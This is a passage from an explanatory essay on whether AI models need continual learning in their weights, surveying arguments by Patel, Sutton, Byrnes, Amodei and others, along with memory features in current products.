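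One objection is that evolution did most of a person's training. Patel answers that the human genome holds only about 3 GB, of which 1 to 2% codes for proteins, while the weights of a leading model take up terabytes. Evolution may have found good settings for learning, but the genome is too small to hold the equivalent of trained weights. He also points out that a fully trained model still needs hundreds of experts to write examples for one more skill, whereas an educated person can learn another programming language without a hundred professors.

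People also learn from sight, sound and touch, which might raise their total input to tens or hundreds of billions of tokens. Patel replies that people who are blind or deaf from birth get much less sensory input but are just as intelligent.

The brain might instead learn efficiently because it is large. It has about 100 trillion connections, against Patel's rough figure of 5 trillion weights for a leading model, and larger models do learn more from the same data. To estimate how much size could help, Patel uses a formula from DeepMind's 2022 study of its Chinchilla model, which predicts a model's error L from its number of weights N and training tokens D:

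L = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

E is the error that remains however large the model and its training set are, and A and B are constants. When developers divide a fixed computing budget optimally between a larger model and more text, the last term is 0.34/0.28, or about 1.2, times the middle one. An infinitely large model would have a middle term of zero. The last term could then grow by a factor of (1 + 1.2)/1.2, or about 1.8, without raising the total error. Because of the exponent 0.28, this allows D to shrink by a factor of

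1.8^(1/0.28) ≈ 8

Patel puts the saving at roughly tenfold, which is tiny compared with the gap he wants to explain. The formula comes from one kind of network over a limited range of sizes, so applying it to an infinitely large network is speculative. Still, the result makes it unlikely that size alone would bring current methods to human efficiency.

A more serious objection comes from *I agree with Dwarkesh that the million-fold sample efficiency gap is real*, a response to Patel that accepts the figure but argues that it measures "the wrong loop". Patel himself gives the reasoning when he describes the companies' bet. Training is a one-time cost spread over billions of sessions, and users care about how quickly the finished model learns within a session, where it can learn from a single remark. The gap therefore matters to Patel's conclusion only if lessons from a session have to be stored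 in the model's weights.

### The case for returning to the weights

Patel gives two reasons why models must learn from their own deployment. First, a cache that grows with every lesson becomes too large. Second, compression helps people generalise. When they learn a job, they keep useful intuitions and lose most of the detail. He mentions people with extraordinary recall of random numbers who struggle with abstractions, but a few unusual people are weak evidence about how a language model should store its experience.

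Patel also considers it wasteful that running models for users, which he estimates takes 30 to 50% of an AI company's computation, does almost nothing to improve them. A model can encounter what customers want from it, how their organisations work and which mistakes it tends to make only when it is in use. Patel compares the model to a brilliant graduate student who studies ever more case studies but is never allowed to take an internship. Copies of a model could also pool what they learn in different jobs, which human workers cannot do. In December 2025, Patel expected diminishing returns from this pooling, because the millionth copy doing consulting work would probably see little that the others had missed.

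Some companies already update their models from deployment. Cursor, which makes a code editor, updates the model that suggests a programmer's next edit, using more than 400 million requests a day. But every request trains the same skill, predicting which edits programmers will accept. There is far less data for learning how one company works, and current weight updates need a lot. Patel therefore treats continual learning and sample efficiency as connected problems. He thinks training a model to reproduce what it does with a full session in its context might overcome the shortage, and he doesn't regard the design of the network as the main obstacle.

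The whole argument can be set out as follows.

| Step | Kind of claim |
|---|---|
| Much of a worker's value comes from knowledge and skill gained on the job | Empirical, and the amount varies between jobs |
| Training before release cannot supply enough of it, because much work cannot be rehearsed and practice elsewhere does not carry over far enough | Empirical, and Patel calls the second half open |
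| Prompts, notes and long contexts cannot supply the rest | Empirical |
| A system that cannot do whole jobs as well as people is not AGI | Definition |
| AGI therefore requires models that learn in their weights after release | Follows from the steps above |
| One workplace provides little data, and current weight updates need a lot | Empirical |
| Developers therefore need much more sample-efficient updates | Follows from the two steps above |

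The conclusion holds only if training before release and the use of context both fall short. Patel could be right that no simulator can teach a model a company's habits, but wrong that the model must learn them in its weights, if it can learn them from good notes. The sample-efficiency figures explain why learning in the weights is hard, but they don't show that it is necessary. Patel's definition of AGI is also demanding. In December 2025, Patel suggested that AGI should be able to completely automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. A system could fall well short of that and still do a large share of the work.

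### Failure and persistence

Jerry Tworek, who worked on OpenAI's reasoning models o1 and o3 and then left to work on this problem, reached a similar conclusion. In The Decoder's *Former OpenAI researcher says current AI models can't learn from mistakes*, he says that things quickly become hopeless once a model fails, because it has no good mechanism for updating its beliefs and internal knowledge. He would not call a system AGI unless it could work through difficulties and get unstuck. Stellar Moments' *Jerry Tworek on Why Static Models Will Never Be AGI* (2026), a summary of the same interview, reports that he now considers continual learning necessary for AGI.

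Tworek's complaint covers both the ability to try something else when stuck during a session and the ability to retain what worked afterwards. Only the second clearly requires anything to persist. The first has improved, according to Patel, who wrote in June 2026 that reinforcement learning was producing agents that try different strategies and keep going when they hit an obstacle. Tworek's other concern, that the training process is fragile, still applies. Developers have to work hard to keep it stable. People rarely start talking gibberish after they learn something new, but a model's training can fail in roughly that way. A system that updated itself every day would need a much more robust process.

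### Long-term memory in a definition of AGI

*A Definition of AGI*, by Dan Hendrycks and more than 30 colleagues, supports part of this view with a score. It defines AGI as an AI that thinks with at least the versatility and skill of a well-educated adult. The researchers base their test on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which divides human intelligence into separate abilities by how people's scores on many tests vary together. The test covers ten abilities, including mathematics, reasoning, vision and speed, each worth 10% of the total.

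Long-term memory storage is one of the ten. It covers stably acquiring and keeping new information from recent experience, and the researchers divide its 10% into three parts:

| Part | Share | Example of a task |
|---|---|---|
| Associative memory | 4% | Format a balance sheet to match a standard discussed earlier in the week |
| Meaningful memory | 3% | Summarise the ending of a novel draft from the day before |
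| Verbatim memory | 3% | Recall an address mentioned earlier in the day |

Associative memory includes applying a user's preferences and corrections without a reminder, which the assistant failed to do on Tuesday. GPT-4 and GPT-5 scored 0% on all three parts. In August 2026 the *A Definition of AGI* website still listed scores only for these two models, which are now well behind the best. GPT-5's total was 57%, and storage accounted for only 10 of the 43 points it lacked. The other 33 were spread over seven other abilities.

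Some critics think the test treats this failure too lightly. Reynolds (2025), in *From Checklists to Clusters*, doubts that a system which retains nothing between sessions can count as generally intelligent. Under equal weighting, however, such a system could make up most of the lost points by scoring 90% for speed. *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) also reports geometric means, which multiply scores together, so a strength in one area cannot make up for a near-total lack in another. For example, GPT-5's four working memory scores are 100, 0, 25 and 50. Their ordinary average is 44, but the paper's geometric mean is about 2.

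The opposite objection is that the score of zero depends on a rule about what counts as part of the system. The researchers turn off external tools in the memory test because they regard retrieval from outside the model as a "capability contortion", a strength that hides a weakness. *a bad definition of agi*, a post on the forum LessWrong, asks why the same rule doesn't exclude written reasoning steps, which use a model's skill with language to make up for weak logic. The researchers tested GPT-5 in a mode that allows such steps. The post also describes a hypothetical mind made of several simple parts that is intelligent only as a whole. Such a mind would fail a test that disconnected its parts, however capable it was.

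This objection is persuasive when assessing what a system can do for an employer, who has no reason to care which component stores the balance-sheet standard. Excluding external memory makes sense when measuring what the model itself retains, but a model with frozen weights will then almost certainly score zero. A test that excludes notes and retrieval also could not detect progress in either, yet *Continual Learning*, a blog essay about the definition, infers from the zero score that there is no trend in this ability from which to forecast AGI.

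The same essay makes a more useful distinction between storing experiences and learning from them. A household robot that forgets which plants it watered last week needs a record it can consult. Learning would mean that looking after those plants also made it better at looking after new ones. The storage tasks mostly test whether a system can keep and use a record, so an assistant with good notes could score well by recalling every correction the editor had made, without becoming a better editor itself.

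## The view that a different kind of learner is needed

Patel thinks models must learn from their work by updating their weights, but he doesn't think the network's design is the main obstacle. Other researchers want to change the learner itself, and expect that today's language models would disappoint even if their developers kept updating them.

Sutskever gave the simplest version of this view on the Dwarkesh Podcast in November 2025, when he said that models generalise dramatically worse than people. He compared them to a student who practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours. Another student who practises for 100 hours and also does well will, he said, probably have the better career. If he is right, updating a model daily would only give it more practice, without fixing how poorly it generalises. His claim would be false if a model could train on a modest number of problems in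 one field and then match people with similar practice on different work. Sutskever said he couldn't discuss his ideas for a remedy openly, so he offered no method or result to test.

### A world bigger than any agent

Rich Sutton shared the 2024 Turing Award for his part in founding modern reinforcement learning. In Sequoia Capital's 2026 podcast interview *Why AI Models Stop Learning, and How to Start It Again*, he and his former student Khurram Javed argue that no amount of training before release could be enough. Their "big world" hypothesis is that the world is vastly more complex than any agent in it. Sutton considers this obvious, because the world contains other agents, and two equally complex minds cannot each hold a full model of the other. An agent therefore has to rely on approximations, and it does best if it fits them to the part of the world it is in and revises them when it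 moves on.

A very small agent can show the advantage of continuing to learn. Suppose it can store only one number and must predict a reading that stays at 10 for 100 steps, then at 20 for 100 steps, and so on. If it fixes the number in advance, its average error is at least 5. If it keeps replacing the number with the latest reading, it is wrong by 10 once every 100 steps, so its average error is 0.1.

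*The Need for a Big World Simulator* (2024) sets two requirements for a test environment that captures the big world hypothesis: extra capacity should not bring diminishing returns, and the best agent of any finite capacity should never stop learning. The alternating reading fails both, because an agent that can store both values and the length of each stretch would have nothing left to learn. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* treats the agent as part of its environment, which constrains the agent whatever its capacity. On this view, larger models would not outgrow the real world's demands in the same way.

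The hypothesis is a good argument for learning that never stops, but it doesn't show where the learning should happen. The small agent follows a fixed rule, "store the latest reading", and only the stored number changes. One could call that number a weight or a note. A language model with frozen weights and a growing set of notes also adjusts to its surroundings, so Sutton and Javed need a further reason to change the weights.

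Sutton's reason is that a language model formed all its concepts by changing its weights, and he sees no sense in letting that happen only once. Javed accepts that some knowledge can stay in the context, but he still wants weights that can change. He gives the example of people who lose the sense of where their limbs are. They can't walk at first, but they can relearn over two or three years by watching their feet. This example has the same limits as Patel's saxophone example.

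Both men reject artificial training data as a substitute. Javed gives the example of a drone that steers by echoes, like a bat. Experts would have to work out what data to generate for it, whereas the drone could learn from its own flights. When the interviewer replied that some self-driving car companies train mainly in simulation, Javed asked how many engineers had built the simulator and kept correcting it against real roads. His reply shows that simulation takes a lot of human work, but not that it fails. He thinks agents should practise in simulators, but only in ones they have learned themselves and can correct.

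### The programme of Oak Lab

In July 2026 Sutton and Javed left the AI research company Keen Technologies to found Oak Lab in Toronto. The lab aims to develop algorithms that "learn in real time without storing or replaying data", according to The Indian Express' *Turing Award winner Richard Sutton’s new venture*. Sutton calls deep learning "weak and inefficient" and says it needs a thorough reworking, as The Decoder's *Turing Award winner Rich Sutton founds Oak Lab to build AI agents* reports.

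Javed says the obstacle to continual learning is the algorithm. Updating a whole model on a single example causes catastrophic forgetting. Companies avoid this by pooling examples from many users, but a person who wants to teach a model something specific has only one stream of experience. Sutton's remedy begins with a separate step size for every weight:

change in weight i = −αᵢ × gᵢ

Here gᵢ is the gradient for that weight and αᵢ is its own step size. If two weights both have a gradient of 10, and their step sizes are 0.1 and 0.0001, the first changes by 1 and the second by 0.001. Most weights would have tiny step sizes, so a new example would barely change them. The system would have to learn the step sizes too. The other part of the remedy is to keep adding new random units to the network and test whether they help, as Sutton's continual backpropagation algorithm does.

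Javed thinks developers would have to train a new foundation model from the beginning to use these methods, because a network has to learn how to learn while it acquires its knowledge. This is the most concrete version of the strong claim, but he cites no experiment in which someone tried to learn the step sizes for a finished model and failed.

The full design, Oak, also has to form its own abstractions. NeurIPS's *The Oak Architecture*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, lists five steps. A household robot might go through them as follows:

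1. It constructs a feature, such as whether a door is open.
2. It sets itself the subtask of making that feature true.
3. It learns an option, a way of acting that gets the door open.
4. It learns a model of what follows when it uses the option.
5. It plans with that model, treating "open the door" as one step in a longer task.

Oak Lab's long-term goal is an agent with a trillion weights that learns and plans on 20 watts. Javed concedes that this is impossible today, since just holding that many weights in memory would probably take more power. He expects it to become possible in five to ten years. Sutton reasons that if efficiency doubles every 18 months, it will improve a hundredfold in ten years, so to reach 20 watts by then, the lab would need a version that runs on 2,000 watts now. Five years would bring only a tenfold gain.

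A convincing demonstration would be a large network that learns for months from one stream of experience without storing any of it, and that acquires new skills while keeping the old ones. Nobody has shown this at the scale of a language model. Javed counts Cursor's model for suggesting edits as continual learning, but it depends on the pooled data he wants to do without. BetaKit's *AI pioneer Richard Sutton founds new research lab* describes the lab as still in its earliest stages. Javed expects results to get worse before they get better, and says this is why large companies stay away. It will also make it hard for outsiders to tell early progress from failure.

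### Byrnes's argument about imitation

In 2026, Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, asked what a system acquires when it imitates a learner. He sets a high standard for continual learning, in which a learner should gain new concepts as well as new facts, be able to go from ignorance to expertise, and discover things that nobody has shown it. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that mastered board games by playing against itself, met this standard within those games.

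His main example is a deep Q-network, a 2013 program that learned Atari games from their scores. It estimates the future reward, Q, of each possible move and corrects the estimate as it plays. In its simplest form, the correction is

new Q = old Q + α × (reward + γ × best next Q − old Q)

where α is the step size and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the old estimate is 5, the reward is 1, the best next estimate is 6, γ is 0.9 and α is 0.1. The new estimate is then 5 + 0.1 × (1 + 5.4 − 5) = 5.14. Over millions of such corrections, random play turns into skilled play.

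Suppose a transformer learns to predict this program's moves over a million steps, as the program gets better at the game Breakout. Developers then freeze the transformer's weights and let it continue playing. Byrnes denies that it would keep improving for another 10 million moves and find strategies far beyond any it had seen. Similarly, he thinks a language model can imitate a person before or after a month of studying a new branch of mathematics, but can't imitate the learning itself well enough to carry it through years of work on an entirely new field.

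He explains why by comparing a transformer with Solomonoff induction, an idealised prediction method that considers every possible program and could not run on any real computer.

| | Solomonoff induction | Transformer trained to predict the next move |
|---|---|---|
| What it can become | Any computable procedure | Any function that a transformer can compute with some fixed setting of its weights |
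| What it imitates | The deep Q-network, including the updates to its weights | The same |
| Where unlimited data would lead it | To the deep Q-network itself | To the fixed transformer that comes closest |

The ideal imitator succeeds because its candidate programs include the deep Q-network and its update rule. The transformer would have to use its activations, the temporary values it computes as it runs, to simulate another network and millions of changes to that network's weights. Byrnes thinks this is hopeless in practice, though he allows that a transformer might reproduce a few updates in context, as von Oswald and colleagues showed.

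### Whether frozen weights can contain a learner

Critics point out that language models no longer learn only by imitation, since developers also train them with reinforcement learning. Byrnes replies that a frozen model must still do any later learning in its activations, however it was trained. His reply is consistent, but it means that the argument depends on how much a transformer can compute without changing its weights and has little to do with imitation.

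One limit is the transformer's depth, because information moves only upward through its layers. An 80-layer model can perform at most 80 layers' worth of consecutive steps before it produces a token, too few for a million updates that each build on the last. However, the model can write down a conclusion and read it again from the first layer. By the time it has written 12,500 tokens, it has run through a million layers in sequence.

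Byrnes doubts that writing helps if the model can't understand what it has written. He imagines training a model on text that excludes linear algebra and everything that depends on it, then putting linear algebra textbooks in its context. To follow the chapter on eigenvectors, a reader must already understand matrices. A person would form these concepts over weeks or months as her brain changed, but the model would process every token with the same weights and have to work the concepts out again. He predicts that it would fail on hard questions beyond the books.

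One critic replies that reinforcement learning could teach a model to write explanations suited to its own early layers. The stored keys and values would then serve the same purpose as updated weights. The critic concedes that current models are bad at this and that reinforcement learning is an inefficient way to teach it. Byrnes says nobody has run the linear algebra experiment. Lampinen and colleagues saw accuracy drop when they replaced familiar names with nonsense words. This fits Byrnes's prediction, but handling a few strange names is a much easier test than learning a new field.

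Success on long tasks won't settle whether a different kind of learner is needed. Byrnes argues that a person could finish an eight-hour programming task without learning anything new if they had read as much code as a model has. He may be right, but the same argument could be used to dismiss almost any success, so only an experiment that controls what the model already knows can decide the question.

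Algorithm distillation, which Laskin and colleagues introduced in 2022, is one attempt at something like the Breakout test. A sequence model trains on records of other agents improving at a task, and then appears to improve within its own context. Byrnes suspects that the model has merely learned good strategies from the later records. He suggests ending the records well before the agents stop improving and checking whether the model outperforms everything in them.

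Byrnes's critics offer small counterexamples. They cite OmniRL, a model trained on artificial tasks. It adapts to unfamiliar tasks but doesn't beat good agents trained specifically for them. In an informal experiment, another critic trained a small recurrent network to imitate a standard rule for choosing among slot machines over 50 rounds, and the network kept learning up to round 100. That rule needs only a count and an average for each machine. The experiment suggests that fixed weights can contain a learning procedure when it builds up only a small amount of knowledge. It doesn't test Byrnes's case, in which there would be enough knowledge to fill a separate network.

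Even if Byrnes is right about models with frozen weights, a language model that updates its weights might still succeed. He agrees that self-distillation, which trains a model to reproduce what it does with extra information in its context, would count as real continual learning. He expects it to fail at producing useful new concepts, but he hasn't argued for this in as much detail as he has for his claim about imitation. When a critic mentioned a new system that proves theorems, he noted that it relied on a proof checker for feedback, and said that time would tell. Another critic had long argued that context alone would not be enough, but found that this outlook led to poor forecasts. This critic now leans towards thinking that occasional fine-tuning on a model's own reasoning will be enough.

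A system would meet Byrnes's standard if it ran for a long time without new human data and ended up with new concepts in its weights. AlphaZero did this at a large scale, but only for games whose rules its developers had supplied. Byrnes says nobody knows how to do it with language models.

### Learning from observation, action and control

A toddler with a new toy might play with it at random, copy another child, follow a parent's instructions or stop to imagine what the toy could do. Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, stress that the child chooses among these ways of learning. In current AI, engineers choose the data, the order of training and the rewards. The paper proposes using three systems to let the machine make these choices itself.

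System A learns from observation, by predicting what it senses. Babies learn this way between 6 and 12 months, when they get better at distinguishing the sounds of their own language and worse at distinguishing those of other languages. System A handles large amounts of data well, but it cannot choose what to observe and struggles to separate causes from correlations. System B learns by acting, through trial and error, as a child learns to walk. It can find new solutions but usually needs many attempts.

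System A and System B can make up for each other's weaknesses. System A gives B a compact description of the world and predictions of what an action will do, so B can plan instead of trying everything. System B gives A better data, because an agent that moves its eyes or pushes an object can learn things it would miss by only watching. A language model's training uses both in a fixed order, first text prediction and then reinforcement learning from human feedback.

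System M, for meta-control, would replace the engineers who set that order. It would monitor simple signals, such as prediction error, uncertainty or a low battery, and open or close connections between A, B and a memory of past episodes. Animals do something similar in sleep, when the brain cuts itself off from the senses and muscles and replays recent experience. A robot that kept mispredicting an object might switch from using its skills to exploring.

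Dupoux and colleagues propose to find a good starting point for all three systems through a process like evolution. During one simulated life, M stays fixed while A and B learn:

(Aᵢ₊₁, Bᵢ₊₁) = Update(M, Aᵢ, Bᵢ, environment)

An outer loop then adjusts the inherited settings that determine M and the initial A and B, so that later agents do better over their whole lives. Each complete life gives the outer loop only one data point. The researchers expect it to need millions of lives, each with millions of data points, for a total of at least 10¹².

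This plan conflicts with Sutton's in two ways. It needs realistic simulators that run faster than real time, but Sutton thinks any simulation people write will be tiny compared with the world. The plan's controller also stays fixed for life, whereas every component of Oak keeps learning. Researchers who think language models learn in the wrong way still disagree about what should replace them.

As a demonstration, Dupoux and colleagues suggest comparing how many attempts machines and people need to learn a new video game, or how many hours of exposure they need to learn a language. Parts of the design already work in games. DeepMind's MuZero learned its own model of Go and planned with it, which contradicts Sutton's remark to Sequoia Capital that no system has learned a model and then planned with it. Javed immediately narrowed the remark to models built on abstractions the system discovered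 itself. But engineers set MuZero's training procedure, and no existing system combines all of System M's functions.

The paper reports no experiments of its own, and it argues against extending current models largely by comparing them with animals. The researchers describe recent methods for adapting models during use as minor variations on a rigid system. They call their own proposal a tentative blueprint and think that fully autonomous learning across a broad range of tasks is probably decades away.

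## The view that long context and external memory are enough

Amodei thinks broad training and a long enough context could together be enough, so developers may not need a new kind of learner or any updates to the weights after release. Much current research takes a similar approach, and *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* observes that the field largely treats continual learning as a matter of managing context.

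### What broad training and context supply

Amodei made his case in February 2026, in Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"*. He began with GPT-1, an early OpenAI model that trained on about a billion words of mostly literary text. Getting better at that text did little to improve its performance on other kinds. Its successor, GPT-2, began to generalise after training on a broad sample of the web. When Amodei gave it a list of house sizes and prices, it continued the pattern, in effect performing a rough linear regression that nobody had taught it.

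Amodei expects reinforcement learning to follow the same course. Developers started with mathematics contests, moved on to code and are now adding many other tasks. In answer to Patel's complaint about teaching models Excel, he says the practice environments have to be varied enough for the model to cope with tasks it has never practised. They don't have to cover every skill, just as the training text didn't have to include every possible sentence. Patel still called this an open question four months later.

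A model also starts a job with far more knowledge than any new employee. Amodei says that models have more knowledge than he does of samurai, baseball and electronics, and that this breadth alone might make them better than people at everything. But general knowledge doesn't include one magazine's rule about hesitations, so a model has to get such facts from its context.

Amodei says in-context learning is like human learning on the job, "but a little weaker and a little short term". A model can take in a million tokens at once, which would take him days or weeks to read. He accepts that models need vastly more training data than people and calls this a genuine puzzle, but guesses that it doesn't matter. He sees training as somewhere between human evolution and human learning, and thinks a trained model adapts well within its context.

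Amodei's main evidence comes from programming. He says that Claude Code's lack of a year's experience at the company is not one of the main complaints he hears about it. Patel replied that a codebase is a ready-made external memory, which few other jobs have. Amodei took this as support for his own view. He argued that if a model can get from reading the code what a new engineer takes six months to learn, it has done that learning in its context.

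This exchange narrows the disagreement to how much of a job exists in a form a model can read. For Patel's video editors, Amodei imagines a model that studies past interviews, the edit history and audience comments, and asks the staff questions. That would work only if those sources contained most of what the editors know. An absence of complaints is also weak evidence. Patel cited a 2025 study in which experienced developers felt more productive with AI tools but, as he recalled it, got about 20% less done.

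### Longer context as an engineering problem

Months of work would not fit in a window of a million tokens. Amodei said that nothing prevents longer windows from working. Developers have to train models on longer contexts and find room for the key-value cache when they serve them. He called both engineering problems, though he said he no longer follows the details of how engineers handle the cache. Patel pointed out that windows grew from 2,000 tokens to 128,000 between 2020 and 2023 and had stayed in roughly the same range since. He added that people report worse answers when contexts get much longer. Amodei suggested that this can happen when a company trains a model on short contexts and serves it with long ones. Patel then asked whether longer training examples would leave room for fewer of them, but they did not settle the question.

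O'Neill and Partridge (2026), who work at Baseten, a company that runs models for customers, disagree in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era*. They argue that nobody can engineer the limit away, because the cache keeps growing, so lasting knowledge has to move into the weights. The earlier estimate of 4 TB for six months of work supports their argument for models with ordinary attention, but the cache grows only in proportion to the work, and the cost of storing it can fall.

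Figures from the chip maker NVIDIA show how much ordinary attention slows down as the context grows. Its researchers compared ordinary attention with TTT-E2E, a method whose time per token does not depend on the length of the context. TTT-E2E was 2.7 times as fast with 128,000 tokens of context and 35 times as fast with two million, though the models had only 3 billion weights. It uses test-time training, which updates the model's weights as it reads the context. One of the more promising ways to speed up long contexts therefore changes the weights that Amodei meant to keep fixed.

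How long the context must be depends on what goes into it. Epoch AI's *The huge potential implications of long context inference* arrives at the same figure for text as the earlier estimate, about 100,000 tokens a day, but recording the screen takes far more. With two screenshots a second and 250 tokens for each, a million tokens last

1,000,000 / (2 × 250) = 2,000 seconds, or about half an hour

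At that rate, 125 eight-hour working days would take 1.8 billion tokens, about 140 times as many as the text alone. Amodei's position is therefore much stronger for text-based work than for video editing, where the important information is often on the screen. Epoch AI also reported that context lengths were growing 30-fold each year. That pace doesn't seem to have lasted, since Gemini 2.5 Pro already accepted a million tokens in 2025 and *Prosaic Continual Learning*, an essay from 2026, still gives a million as the current size.

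Amodei is certain that existing methods can bring in trillions of dollars of revenue, but he thinks only that they "may just be enough" for what he calls a country of geniuses in a data center, meaning a large population of AI systems as capable as Nobel Prize winners. He says he doesn't know, and that there may be gaps. Anthropic is also working on continual learning, and he saw a good chance of solving it within a year or two. When Patel asked when an AI would be as good as a human editor after six months in the job, Amodei guessed one to three years, at roughly even odds.

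Amodei also said that continual learning "might not be a barrier at all". Critics once claimed that models could handle grammar but not meaning, or could not reason, and these barriers disappeared as models grew. This suggests that continual learning may follow the same pattern, but Amodei also names the need for data as a barrier that turned out to be real, and we can't tell from this history whether continual learning is a real barrier too.

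### Learning that need not resemble a person's

Nathan Lambert, who writes the newsletter Interconnects, argues in *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning* (2025) that continual learning as Patel describes it doesn't matter for the course AI is on. He thinks developers only need to keep scaling their systems to get something indistinguishable from what people do. He compares the industry to aircraft makers who stopped imitating birds long ago and are trying to get from the Wright brothers' machine to the Boeing 737 as quickly as possible. He expects language model systems to learn continually, but not in the way humans do.

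Lambert repeats a question the AI researcher François Chollet asked Patel: how does adapting to a new task differ from learning on the fly? If they are the same, models that pick up context quickly already have the beginnings of the missing ability. But Chollet's question doesn't address whether the adaptation lasts. The editor's assistant adapted on Monday but had retained nothing by Tuesday. Lambert's proposed solution is better memory features. He wrote in August 2025 that ChatGPT's had already improved a great deal, and predicted that stronger models would make such features start to seem magical within 18 months, or by early 2027.

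In the other half of his argument, Lambert says he would rather have AI systems that assist people than drop-in replacements for them. He doesn't think AGI requires such replacements, and he believes we already have AGI. His goal is reasonable, but it doesn't answer Patel, who was predicting how much white-collar work AI could take over. AI may not need to work the way humans do to take over that work, but it would still have to produce the results people need.

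Greenblatt accepted more of Patel's case than Lambert did, including that learning on the job is useful. He regards AI's shortfalls in self-assessment and sample efficiency as differences of degree that are shrinking. He expects developers to compensate for low sample efficiency by, for example, building many practice environments, spending heavily on computation where feedback is scarce, and training a skill once and then deploying it in every copy. He guesses that AI will fully automate AI research before it can match the best people at learning from limited experience on the job.

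The discussion under his reply produced little public evidence that reinforcement learning algorithms were becoming more efficient. The case that they were rested mostly on companies' strong incentives to improve them and on the expectation that more capable models learn faster. Greenblatt's point also doesn't favour context over weights, since more efficient learning would make small weight updates more useful too. He did think it plausible that better continual learning would come mainly from building on in-context learning.

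### How products carry experience forward

Existing products combine several techniques, none of which changes the model. In compaction, the model summarizes the session so far as the context window fills up, and the harness starts a fresh context with the summary in place of the full history. *The Memory Problem*, a newsletter article, calls this the industry's pragmatic answer and names OpenAI's version as an example. Anthropic also offers context editing, which deletes old tool results, such as the text of a web page the agent no longer needs, and leaves the conversation in place.

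Repeated compaction produces summaries of summaries, so a detail that one summary omits will be missing from all later ones unless the harness has a copy elsewhere. Patel's trouble with Claude Code's summaries is an example.

Notes can preserve such details outside the session. Anthropic's *How Claude remembers your project*, a guide to Claude Code, describes two kinds. Users write standing instructions in CLAUDE.md files, and Claude writes its own notes, called auto memory, from users' corrections and preferences. Claude Code loads both at the start of each session. According to Engineer's Codex's *Claude Code Now Remembers What It Learns Across Sessions*, it loads only the first 200 lines of an index file to keep the notes from filling the context window, and the details go into separate topic files.

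When the store is too large to load, the system has to retrieve the relevant parts. Some systems convert each note and the current request into vectors and fetch the notes whose vectors are closest to the request. Others let the model list, search and open files. Either way, something has to prompt the search. Suppose the editor's rule about hesitations is in a file about transcripts, and she now asks for subtitles for a video. The rule may well apply, but the request doesn't mention transcripts and the file doesn't mention subtitles. A person who had absorbed the magazine's taste would probably think of the rule without looking anything up. An index that is always in the context helps, because it at least shows the model that the transcript file exists, but an index of fixed length can hold less detail about each item as the system learns more.

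A skill file contains instructions for one kind of task, sometimes with code that the model can run. In a common format, the context initially holds only each skill's name and a short description, and the model opens the full file when a task seems to match. After working on a few transcripts, an agent might save its sequence of steps along with a small program that flags any words the agent has removed. The program will do the same thing every time, so it is more dependable than a sentence of advice.

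### A correction from Monday to Tuesday

Anthropic's *Memory tool* documents a system of this kind for developers who build their own applications on Claude. The tool gives Claude a directory of files called /memories. Claude has no direct access to the files. It issues commands, and the developer's application carries them out and returns the results. If the magazine's application used this tool, the editor's correction would travel as follows:

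1. On Monday, the application sends Claude the transcript with the memory tool switched on. Claude asks to view /memories before it starts work, and the application reports that the directory is empty.
2. Claude cuts the hesitations, and the editor explains the rule. Claude issues a "create" command with a file name and a line of text, such as "Keep speakers' hesitations in interview transcripts". The application saves the file.
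3. The session ends and its context disappears. The file remains in the magazine's own storage.
4. On Tuesday, the application opens a new session. Claude views the directory, finds the file and asks to read it. The application returns the text, which becomes part of the new context.
5. When Claude reaches an "um", attention can draw on the saved sentence as it drew on the editor's remark the day before, and Claude keeps the word.
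6. If the magazine later changes its rule, Claude can replace the sentence with a "str_replace" command. Anthropic illustrates the command by changing a favourite colour from blue to green.

In the notation of the first section, the correction added one sentence to s and left θ unchanged. It took effect immediately after a single remark, and the editor can open the file to check how Claude understood her.

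Several of these steps can fail. Claude may not save the correction, or may save it too narrowly, as a fact about Monday's transcript. Vectorize's *Claude Code Memory* explains that in Claude Code, Claude decides whether something would be useful in a future conversation, and doesn't save something in every session. Claude also may not follow a note after loading it. Anthropic tells users that Claude treats its memory files as context, not as enforced rules, and that it follows short, specific instructions more consistently. Anyone who needs to rule out an action has to block it with separate code.

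The store also needs upkeep. According to Anthropic's documentation, quoted by Vectorize, it accumulates duplicates, contradictions and outdated entries over many sessions. A feature called Dreams has Claude review and clean up an existing store. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents* describes another product that lets several agents share a store, logs which agent and session each memory came from, and lets developers restore an earlier version. Copies of a model can therefore pool some of what they learn, an advantage Patel expected from updating a model's weights.

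### How much of a job notes can hold

*Prosaic Continual Learning* works out how long a system like this could last. It assumes that a model finishes each task by writing short memories, which stay in the context permanently, and longer documentation, which the model consults when necessary. With a window of a million tokens and tasks that need 500,000, half the window is left for memories. Ten tasks a day at 1,000 tokens of memories each would fill it in

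500,000 / (10 × 1,000) = 50 days

The figures are invented and deliberately pessimistic. If most memories were only pointers to the documentation, 1,000 tokens a day might be enough, and the space would last for 500 days. By then the developer would have released a better model, which could compress the notes and keep using them. Unlike notes, weight updates don't carry over to the next model, so a company that relied on them would have to repeat the training with every release.

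The calculation also shows that by day 50, each task would begin with 500,000 tokens of memories, relevant or not, which is as many as the task itself needs. Even with a saved cache, ordinary attention would read all of them for every token the model writes. Storing the knowledge in the weights avoids that computation. A note takes less compute than a round of training for a rule that matters once a month, but training may well take less for knowledge that an employee uses in every sentence.

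Writing good notes is also difficult. The model has to work out what it knows that a fresh copy would not, which parts will matter later, and how the copy will interpret a few words out of context. *Prosaic Continual Learning* blames this difficulty for the poor quality of early memory features, and reports that one recent model, Kimi K2.5, keeps bringing up notes that have nothing to do with the task. It proposes training the skill directly. A model would do a task and write its notes, new copies would use the notes on other tasks, and the reward would be

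reward = later copies' performance − a penalty for the length of the notes

About 89% of the later tasks would be similar to the first, 10% would be quite different and 1% would be identical. A model would learn from the different tasks to ignore notes that don't apply. The essay includes no experiment, but the proposal fits easily into how developers already train models, and it would improve note-taking without any learning after release.

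A harder objection is that some knowledge may not fit into notes, however well a model writes them. The investment firm a16z makes this argument in *Why we need continual learning*. It accepts that context-based systems work but asks whether they are near their limit, since people know many things they cannot put into words. Examples are Patel's saxophonist and a video editor's sense of when a pause has gone on too long. A model can write "cut pauses that drag" in its notes, but the skill is recognising which pauses drag.

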